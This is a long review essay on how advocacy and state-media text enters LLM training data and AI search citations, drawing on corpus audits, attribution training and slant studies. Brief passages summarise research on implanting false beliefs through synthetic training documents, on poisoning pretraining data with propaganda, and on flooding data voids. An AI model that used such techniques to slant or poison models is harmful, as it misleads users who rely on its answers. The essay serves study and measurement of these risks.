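Nobody seems to have counted the pages from advocacy groups, NGOs or campaign wikis in an open training corpus, though Dodge and colleagues published an audit of C4, an earlier web corpus, in 2021. The nearest recent count is of news outlets. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label 473,837 documents from Dolma 3. The models labeled 3.84% left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning. As a check, the researchers compared the addresses of the slanted documents with a list of 94 popular American news sites. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 1.09% of the whole sample and right-leaning ones for 0.20%.

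The result of that check depends on the list of outlets, and any count of advocacy sites would have the same weakness. The list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which may explain part of the gap. It has no category for advocacy groups, so a page from an environmental campaign or a trade association could affect the first pair of figures but not the second.

An outsider could adapt the method. The hard part is drawing up a fair list of domains, which would need to include trade associations and company-funded groups as well as repair campaigners. The outsider would also have to decide whether to include borderline cases such as the AI Incident Database. The rest is mostly mechanical. Common Crawl's public index shows which pages of a domain the crawler captured. FineWeb stores each page's address beside its text, so a short program can match addresses against the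 list and count pages and tokens. It should report totals with and without repeated addresses, since counting repeats doubled the total for state media.

Matching addresses would miss copies on mirror sites. To find these, the researcher could search the corpus for a distinctive sentence from each of a random sample of entries. Ceron and colleagues point to search engines for particular corpora and to a public method for searching and counting in large corpora, which Elazar and colleagues described in *What's in My Big Data?* in 2024. To estimate a wiki's share of the text on a subject, the researcher could use the same tools to search for the names of, say, 200 products that have entries, and work out how much of the matching text comes from the wiki or its copies. This is possible only with open corpora, and not with all of them, because some, such as the older Pile, don't include addresses.

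### The claim without its author

FineWeb keeps each page's web address in a separate field, but ordinary pretraining doesn't show it to the model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) criticizes standard training for treating every document as the same kind of sample, whether it is a joke about Apple's Tim Cook or a biography of him. If the wiki's name isn't in the extracted text, nothing in next-token prediction connects the claim to the wiki.

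Without its web address, an incident page from the Consumer Rights Wiki may read much like a news summary, but a theme article becomes an argument with no sign of who is making it. Someone reading it on the site can see that it comes from campaigners, but the model gets only the text.

Comparing sources during training is also difficult. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, notes that training often doesn't present several documents together, let alone several on one subject. To detect that the wiki contradicts the manufacturer, a model would have to rely on what it had already learned, which also lacks clear attribution.

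### Putting the address back

The simplest remedy is to put the address in front of the text. Gao and colleagues did this for the first 90% of training, using only the name of the site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model then learned

P(next token | site, earlier tokens) instead of P(next token | earlier tokens)

For the last 10% of training, they left the address out so that the model would also work without one. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but they found gains with four model sizes and three sets of training data.

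The address also changed how the finished model behaved. On a common-sense test with no worked examples, the model scored 60.9% when the researchers put a trivia site's address before the question and 53.6% when they put the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had therefore learned what text from different sites tends to be like. But scrambled addresses worked too, which suggests that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source.

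Gao and colleagues trained the model to predict each document but not its address, so this method doesn't teach a model to cite anything. They left the address out because training on it slightly hurt the model's test scores. They also used only the site's name, so a wiki's neutral incident pages and its campaigning theme articles would have the same label.

Later research has mostly tested which labels speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared full URLs with quality scores and with labels for topic and format. Only the URLs helped, and a model that had them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels also help if they are detailed enough, and that some labels help even at the end of a document. A label such as "run by campaigners" would be very coarse by this standard, so it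 might not speed up training. It could still be useful for judging sources, which neither paper tested. *The SMeL Test* describes the models trained with such labels as small proofs of concept.

### Training a model to name its source

Getting a model to name the document behind an answer is harder. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave identifiers to 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used only half of the documents to teach it to answer questions with citations. They tested it on questions from the other half.

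Putting one identifier at the beginning or end of each document mostly failed. The researchers think the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole and couldn't recall it from a single fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those. The repetition increased the amount of training text by about 80%. A single identifier gave reasonable results when the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it, but this makes each answer longer.

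*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real documents, which are messier, from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and the scientific literature, and identified them by title. Adding the title to the end of each chunk of text barely helped with scientific papers, where only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct. The researchers then generated practice questions, some asking what a named document contained and others asking for an answer along with the titles that supported it. This raised the figure to 32.6%, but took about seven times as much generated text as the original documents contained.

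| Citations that were correct or supported the answer | Title added to the text | With practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| General web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| New documents written for the test | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Wikipedia started far ahead. Even without any of this extra pretraining, 20.0% of the model's citations for Wikipedia questions were good. Huang and colleagues explain this partly by memorisation and partly by the titles, which are usually just the name of the subject and so are easy to guess. A model asked where it learned about the thermostat might therefore name Wikipedia more readily than a campaign wiki, even if the wiki was the real source. Nobody has tested this with campaign wikis, and the models in these experiments are small by current standards. The results improved with size, but only with the special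 training: GPT-4.1, a much larger model that didn't have it, got 23.0% for Wikipedia and zero for web pages and scientific papers. (The researchers couldn't restrict GPT-4.1 to real titles, as they did with the small models.)

Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by teaching models to cite only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would backfire with advocacy-run reference works, because the model would repeat campaigners' claims without attribution and name its sources only where readers least need to know them.

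### Do models learn whom to trust?

A model that can tell where a statement comes from might learn to give some sources more weight. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people. A typical training statement combined a random tag, an invented name and a real one, to convey, for example, that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with a second tag never did. In the next stage, the model read new statements, some with each tag, that had no related questions and answers. It absorbed more from the statements whose tag had been reliable.

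The effect was small, though it grew with model size, and it was inconsistent. When the researchers asked the model directly who a name referred to, it did better on statements with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and they couldn't explain why.

"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data, not necessarily true. A wiki would look reliable by this measure if other sites had copied its mistakes. If it alone reported a real change to a thermostat, the report wouldn't make it look more reliable, because no other text would confirm it. The model can learn a source's record only if something in the text identifies the source. Without the address, a campaign's favourite phrases might identify it, but that is speculation.

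A plain warning in the text may not be enough either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained further on invented documents that presented false claims as fact. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still led the models to treat the claims as true. The notices made a difference mainly for the most outlandish claims. The documents were written to implant a belief, so the effect may well be weaker for a few wiki pages among trillions of tokens. But developers still have reason not to assume that a label such as "published by a campaign group" would make a model more cautious about the text below it.

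## Does training on one-sided text change what a model says?

Training a model on enough one-sided text can change its answers. The fullest evidence concerns Chinese state media, which publish far more than any campaign wiki could. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) uses six studies to trace such text from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. The researchers argue that companies and interest groups could influence models in the same way, but they did not test either case.

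### From the newspaper to the training data

China's central government sends scripted articles to newspapers to print. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that appeared to follow these scripts, and added 198,872 from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open corpus that was built from Common Crawl and has about 189 million Chinese documents.

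They compared the five-word sequences in pairs of documents and scored each pair's similarity from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other thought 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched state text. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the search term. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The same kind of search for text from Chinese Wikipedia matched only 0.13% of the corpus. Although state text is a small share of the corpus, it therefore makes up a large share of the text on its own subject. A wiki entry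 might similarly make up a large share of the text about an obscure thermostat.

The researchers could identify only 12% of the matching documents as coming from government or news sites. Most of the documents shared passages with a state article but weren't complete reprints, and the researchers think this is mainly because official phrases spread across the Chinese internet. A developer that excluded every official site would keep most of this text and lose the best clue to where the text came from.

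OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised any of the text. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state articles and about as many from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending, allowing for small differences. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

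Models memorise only a little of their training text, so even a low rate suggests that the companies trained on this wording, though it doesn't establish which sites the wording came from. The researchers also considered whether official phrases are easier to guess, but these typically had more possible endings than the phrases from other web pages.

### What the added text did to a model

Finding text in a corpus doesn't show that it changes what a model says, so Waight and colleagues tested its effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on general Chinese web pages. The articles for the second version matched the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They saved a copy of each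 version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English.

They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had not read the extra documents, and chose the answer that was more favourable to China:

win rate = questions on which the retrained model's answer was more favourable ÷ all questions

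A win rate of 50% would mean no difference. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was nearly 80%. The win rate counts a slightly warmer answer the same as a glowing one, so it doesn't show how many answers praised the government. The other two sets of documents also raised the win rate, but by less. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the extra effect of the scripted articles is the better evidence that one-sided text matters.

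When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes, but the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy. Other answers changed less. The original model already described Chinese local elections as fair to a certain extent, and the version trained on web pages called them fair without that qualification.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results. But the effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, so later training can hide or undo some of what a model learned in pretraining.

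An anonymous referee of the paper objected that real training data mixes government text with neutral and critical material, whereas the extra training here used almost nothing but government text. That text also came last, and models tend to retain their most recent training more strongly. Waight and colleagues accept that they can't say how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. It shows that such text can shift a model's output, but the shift may not be the same size in ChatGPT or Claude.

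### The same question in two languages

If state text influences commercial models, the influence should be stronger when people ask in the language of that text. Waight and colleagues therefore asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

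With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern was the same for questions that real users had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers ran these audits between November 2023 and September 2024 and tested for memorised phrases in January 2025, but they have since repeated the main tests on newer models. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. In Chinese, all nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, and the researchers left out questions that a model had refused to answer in either language. That seems fairer than the original method, in which a refusal usually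 lost to a real answer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest gap. Its Chinese answer won only 59% of the time because its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models with each other, puts DeepSeek's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China at about 40 times the average. A small gap between languages is therefore poor evidence of neutrality. The method would also miss most of the influence of a wiki that exists only in English, since there would be no second language to compare.

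The newer models also completed more of the state phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*. But the researchers told these models to continue the text without commentary, an instruction the older ones didn't get, so the figures for the two generations aren't strictly comparable.

The last of the six studies looked beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. In early 2025, they asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language. In countries with little press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable.

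The pattern mostly disappeared for questions about the United States or China, so the models weren't simply more polite in some languages. It held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English, and it held for three of the four models when the researchers used Chinese instead. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, which the Claude models often avoided.

Countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways, and ordinary people there may also write more cautiously about their governments. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational and argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together. Their argument is persuasive for China, where they found the text, tested its effect and saw the expected pattern in commercial models. For the 37 other countries, they have only the pattern in commercial models.

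### Left and right in English

Partisan news and social media are closer to advocacy than state media are, because their authors compete with opponents who can answer back. An early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, both tiny by today's standards, on six partisan collections. Training generally moved a model's score on a political questionnaire in the direction the text leaned. Social media posts changed RoBERTa's score for social values by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. There were exceptions, including a model that ended up further left on economics when trained on later posts from right-leaning parts of Reddit than when trained on earlier ones.

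Ceron and colleagues studied larger models without changing their training. They took random samples from Dolma 3 and four other datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and used a sixth, smaller dataset in full. They removed documents that weren't in English. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two broke ties. On a test set of news articles that people had labelled, this method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning documents.

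| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example answers | Training Olmo 3 to follow instructions | 6.28 | 0.96 |
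| Preferred and rejected answers | Training Olmo 3 on preferences | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The two smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining have the most lopsided ratios. They contain less political text, but that text leans further left. The ratios don't measure accuracy, and a left-leaning document could be a careful news report or a campaign leaflet.

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues looked at eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. A dataset's stance on an issue was

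stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

This score is +1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They wrote 72 versions of each statement, collected 30 answers to each version (2,160 per statement), and averaged the answers into a score on the same scale.

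The correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The exception was Pythia, the model trained on the Pile. Its correlation was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so zero can't be ruled out. The researchers think Pythia's many unusable answers explain this.

These correlations don't show that the data caused the models' stances. Each one rests on only eight issues, and nobody changed the data to see whether the model would change. A bigger problem is that the stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's opinions would probably match Dolma 3 almost as well as they match the data it trained on. The study therefore can't separate the effect of one dataset from that of English-language web text in general, and a single publisher's contribution would be far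 too small to see.

The evidence on later training is also mixed. Ceron and colleagues found that models' views correlated strongly with the data developers use after pretraining, but *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which compared models' views on US Supreme Court cases with their training data, found no significant correlation with the data from that stage.

Later training can also make a slant harder to see. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in directions associated with partisan text, the earlier version wrote partisan answers to politically charged prompts, while the assistant stayed balanced. They conclude that the partisan structure is still there but no longer affects the text. Their measure of internal partisanship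 moved by exactly the same amount in both versions, but this follows from how they calculated it, and they used only 12 prompts. Still, a chatbot's even tone wouldn't prove that its training had left no slant.

### What carries over to a small wiki

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. China's state media meet most of these conditions for Chinese politics. A repair campaigner's wiki in English clearly doesn't meet the last. Its volunteers may use some phrases consistently, but they can't make hundreds of newspapers print them.

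Unlike a campaigner, a government can also remove its opponents' pages, so studies of state media's influence partly measure the effect of missing criticism. For an obscure product, though, the result could be similar without censorship, because the wiki's entry may be nearly all the text about it in a model's training data.

This makes the Llama 2 experiment more relevant to wikis than it first appears. The model had read very little Chinese, so there was little other text to offset the scripted news. It read at most 512 tokens of each of the 6,400 documents, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total, which is at most about two and a half times the estimated size of the whole Consumer Rights Wiki. The main difference is that the model in the experiment read the one-sided text all at once at the end of its training, whereas in ordinary pretraining a wiki's pages would be scattered among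 trillions of other tokens.

A model seems to draw mainly on Chinese training text when it answers a question in Chinese. When a question names a rare product, such as an unusual thermostat, the model could plausibly draw mainly on the few pages that mention it, but none of these studies tested this.

A side study by Waight and colleagues offers some evidence that models' answers often reflect large sources rather than small ones. They collected childhood vaccine schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, when a child should receive a particular dose. The models gave the American timing between 65% and 78% of the time. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local answer in an estimated 8% of cases if the country was home to 60% of the language's speakers, and in 17% if it was home to 98%. The prompts didn't name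 the country, which partly explains these results. But even when almost all of a language's speakers lived in one country, GPT-4o usually gave the more common answer instead of that country's official one. A campaign wiki would probably have little influence on what a model says about a popular phone that thousands of sites have reviewed.

What counts as a bad result also differs. The experiments on state media measured how favourable the answers were, but not how accurate. If a manufacturer really did disable thermostats that people had paid for, a model that has read the wiki should be less favourable to the manufacturer than one that hasn't. The harm would come if the model repeated an error, adopted the campaign's wording as its own, or assumed that the company's other products are just as bad.

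This kind of influence can be unintentional, since the wiki's contributors may be writing only for shoppers. Some people deliberately try to plant text in training data, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how feasible that is.

### The experiment that would settle it

The best test would randomise which entries are in a model's training data. Researchers could take an open corpus and choose 400 incidents that a campaign wiki covers, each involving a different company. They would keep the wiki's entries for a random half of the incidents and remove the other half's entries, along with any copies. They would then train a model on this corpus and compare its answers about the two halves. The halves should be similar in everything else, including how much newspapers wrote about them, so a consistent difference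 in the answers would be the effect of the entries.

Training even a modest model from scratch is expensive, but this design needs only one or two runs because the comparison is between incidents within a model. If about half of the answers in each group had some feature, such as calling the company's conduct deceptive, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(0.25 ÷ 200 + 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.05

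A difference of about 10 percentage points would then be distinguishable from chance. A second model with the two halves swapped would make the test more sensitive.

The researchers would ask the model what happened in each incident, how it would describe the company's conduct and whether the company is worse than its rivals. They would check the facts against court filings and company notices, and have the wording rated by people who don't know which entries the model was trained on. To separate the effect of framing from that of information, they could train another model on the same entries after an editor had rewritten them in neutral language. To measure the effect of selection, they could use a further version that adds the company's side wherever the wiki left it out. They should also run the test with a trade association's records, since there is no reason to assume that only campaigners'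 text has this effect.

A cheaper version would continue pretraining an existing open model, as Waight and colleagues did, but with the entries mixed sparsely into ordinary web text. This would answer much of the referee's objection, although the entries would still come late in the model's training.

If the entries made answers more accurate and no harsher than the neutral rewrites did, developers would have little reason to filter out such wikis. If they made answers harsher only on subjects that few other pages covered, developers could look for more sources on those subjects. If they made no difference, the pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question would matter much more than the ones it trained on.

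## How often do AI search tools cite advocacy sources?

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked three AI search tools about mental health in English and found, in *Sources of Truth*, that 13.3% of the citations went to nonprofit and advocacy groups. This is the best figure available, but it doesn't separate campaigners from professional bodies. Nobody seems to have counted citations of campaign wikis. How likely a tool is to cite a wiki entry depends on the subject and on how the tool turns a question into a list of links.

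### From the question to the citation

A chatbot with a search tool doesn't always use it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, through the company's interface for developers. The model searched the web for 12.1% of the plain questions and for 88.4% of those that ended with a request to list sources. When a model doesn't search, the wiki's thermostat entry can influence its answer only through training.

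If the model searches, it first turns the question into one or more queries. The shopper's question might become the thermostat's name plus "features removed", which resembles a campaigner's wording, or its name plus "firmware release notes", which resembles the manufacturer's. The choice of wording could determine whose page comes first. Outsiders seldom see these queries. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports that its author could not observe the queries, the candidate pages, their ranking scores or the pages the model read.

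AI search tools send queries to a search engine, which can only return pages in its index, its stored record of the web. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a policy advocacy institute in Washington, reports that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google, while OpenAI has used both Bing and Google and discloses less. A new wiki may be in one index but not another.

Many of the sites that compete with the wiki for citations block AI systems. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching pages to answer questions. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, argue that blocking makes reliable information harder to find. The effect probably varies by tool. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers, couldn't read 11.7% of the pages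 that Google's AI Overviews cited, compared with 14.0% of ordinary search results. Google therefore seems to cite some pages that block other automated readers.

When a newspaper's article is behind a paywall, the search engine may list it, but the chatbot may get only the opening lines. The wiki's summary of the same article is free to read in full, so the chatbot may cite the wiki for details that a reporter uncovered.

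Next, the search engine ranks the pages. An entry with the thermostat's exact name in its title should match the query closely. Matching can be crude. Nguyen and colleagues found an answer about anxiety medication that cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. But search engines also favour sites that many others link to, which hurts a small wiki. Chatbots also seem to cite a site less when it ranks poorly. Peec AI, a company that tracks AI citations, reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI features cited Grokipedia less when it fell in Google's results in early 2026.

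The software then gives the model the full text of some pages, or only the passages that look relevant. A single passage from the wiki's entry may leave out a notice at the top that the entry lacks sources, or the company's reply further down.

Finally, the answer links to some of the pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 651 queries, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer, and 64% of its citations led to providers' own websites. Gemini cited 10.1 pages per answer, and 83% of its citations led to third parties. A wiki would therefore have a much better chance of being cited by Gemini.

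These numbers depend heavily on the questions. A typical ChatGPT answer about mental health had 10 to 12 links, but a few had so many that they raised the average to 32.

### What the audits count

Nguyen and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results, and the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. In June and July 2026, volunteers asked each tool 20 questions in English, five times with a request for sources and five times without. The 600 answers contained 10,972 citations. A program sorted these into nine types by web address, and its labels agreed well with those of human coders.

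Nonprofit and advocacy groups received 19.0% of citations on Perplexity, 17.4% in AI Overviews and 10.0% on ChatGPT. Their share across all three tools was 13.3%, but it would be 15.5% if each tool counted equally, because ChatGPT supplied about 59% of the citations. For questions about help in a crisis, their share was 41.6%, presumably because nonprofits run many of the helplines.

The category includes both the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which campaigns for patients and their families, and the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual that American doctors use for diagnosis. A chatbot that cites the psychiatric association on how doctors diagnose depression isn't relying on campaign material. The share for groups that mainly campaign is therefore probably well below 13.3%. Governments, hospitals and universities also publish a great deal about mental health,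 but not about narrower subjects such as discontinued thermostats.

Encyclopedias and other reference wikis received 3.9% of the citations, nearly all of them from ChatGPT. A campaign wiki could be counted in this category or the nonprofit one, depending on who classified it.

Questions about companies are closer to the shopper's question. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) covers 167,551 citations from answers about 128 brands in 13 languages. Its main analysis uses 131,514 of them, for 66 brands from northern and central Europe, and has no category for nonprofits or advocacy groups. Company websites make up 16.4%, Wikipedia 3.9%, review platforms 0.3% and "other web" 77.0%. An entry in a consumer-rights wiki would be counted as "other web", along with shops, blogs and most newspapers.

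Żatuchin did not check the labels against human judgment, and some were badly wrong. The program at first recognised only one of Gemini's roughly 23,000 citations as a company website, because Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides the destination. A correction raised the number to 1,477. Żatuchin discloses working for a company that makes tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

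In the largest of the three audits, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations from answers to real users' questions of every kind. A public comparison site had collected the answers from 12 OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models between March and May 2025. News sites received 9.0% of the citations and social media 10%. Yang identified news, government and academic sites from lists and web addresses, and sorted only the 200 most cited domains by hand. This left 60.1% of the citations unclassified, almost certainly including any citations to small campaign wikis.

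| Audit | Citations | Nonprofits and advocacy groups | Wikis | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, mental health | 10,972 | 13.3% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Żatuchin, brands | 131,514 | No category | 3.9% (Wikipedia only) | 77.0% |
| Yang, all subjects | 366,087 | No category | Shown only on a chart | 60.1% |

Yang also scored news outlets by the politics of the Twitter users who share their articles. Depending on the provider, 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations went to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to 1.2% to right-leaning ones. These scores are based on an outlet's audience, so they don't show whether it campaigns and can't be used to count advocacy groups.

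That count wouldn't be hard to make, because the data from all three audits is public. The list of domains needed to count advocacy pages in a training corpus would work here too. It would be best to report the share of answers that cite at least one advocacy source as well as advocacy sources' share of all citations, because a few ChatGPT answers with enormous lists of links could dominate the second figure.

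### Citations of Grokipedia

Grokipedia, whose slant varies by subject, is the only ideological encyclopedia with a published count of its citations in AI search tools. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many, in a database of AI answers kept by Ahrefs, the search-marketing company where Law works. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and from AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with far fewer from Copilot and Gemini. All four tools belong to companies other than xAI, which owns Grokipedia.

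The count depends on which prompts Ahrefs put in its database, so it doesn't show how often real users saw Grokipedia cited. A comparison with Wikipedia is more informative. Ahrefs estimates that Wikipedia received 1,615 times as many visits from search engines as Grokipedia. Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia was therefore about 23 times as prominent in AI citations as in search traffic. People can encounter an encyclopedia's content through a chatbot even if few of them visit the site.

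Law's count, published on 3 March 2026, is probably too high now. A month later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported that Grokipedia's visibility had fallen further in Google's results, Google's AI features and ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a newer total.

### Pages that chatbots read but don't credit

Citation counts miss pages that influenced an answer without getting a link. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, looked for such pages in 13,929 logged answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from the same comparison site that Yang used. For each answer, the researchers calculated

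attribution gap = pages in the model's search log − pages cited in the answer

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues estimated that a typical Gemini or Sonar answer left about three relevant pages uncredited, after adjusting for the answer's subject and length. GPT-4o appeared to leave far fewer, but they suspect that OpenAI's logs list little beyond the pages the answer cites. The logs were clearly incomplete, since about 7% of GPT-4o's citations weren't in them.

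The researchers may also have overestimated the gap, because they assumed that the model used every page in its log. A logged page may not have affected the answer.

Gemini's 92% depends on what counts as a citation. In Yang's data from the same site, Google's models averaged 4.7 citations per answer. Strauss and colleagues counted only references in the answer's text, because they found that the site's own data didn't clearly separate citations from search results. Some of Yang's citations may therefore be pages that Gemini found but never linked in its text. The 92% figure also doesn't describe Google's consumer products today, since only 7.1% of the AI Overviews that Nguyen and colleagues collected had no links.

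It is still hard to measure how often AI search tools read pages without citing them. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined answers captured in July 2026. Perplexity and Gemini showed only the pages they cited. ChatGPT provided a separate list of 1,481 search results, but only 5 of the 604 pages it cited were on that list, so it can't have chosen its citations from the list alone.

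Readers will find it harder to discount an advocacy page if the answer doesn't cite it. Suppose a chatbot reads the wiki's thermostat entry and a short news report, then links only to the report. If the answer repeats the wiki's claim that the company "crippled" the device, the shopper will probably attribute the word to the newspaper or the chatbot. A shopper who checks the link won't find the word there or know where else to look. A link to the wiki would at least let the shopper see who wrote the entry, even if the answer didn't say they were campaigners.

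### Why slanted sites get cited

The sharpest dispute over why AI search tools cite advocacy sources concerns Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard attributed this to deliberate flooding, in which a publisher releases so much material that some of it gets into training data and search results.

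In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) blame data voids instead. A data void is a subject on which a search finds few pages, so one motivated publisher can supply most of them. They ran 13 prompts through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all of the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

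Of the 34 citations, 20 came from five prompts about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as claims about particular laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The other 14 came from five prompts adapted from NewsGuard's report. Three prompts about broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked produced no citations. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful flooding would have produced citations for all kinds of prompts.

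This shows that obscurity matters, but it doesn't rule out flooding, because propagandists have good reason to flood subjects that few other sources cover. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and Riddle, an online publication about Russia, considers the two accounts compatible. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a data void artificially. Their study is also small, with 416 answers from only 13 prompts. It measured what chatbots said and cited, so it can't show how much Pravda text is in the chatbots' training data.

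In late 2025, FDD researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and 57% of the answers cited what FDD calls state-aligned media. FDD's memo attributes this to open access, because outlets such as Al Jazeera publish a great deal and let anyone read it, while many Western newspapers have paywalls or block AI crawlers.

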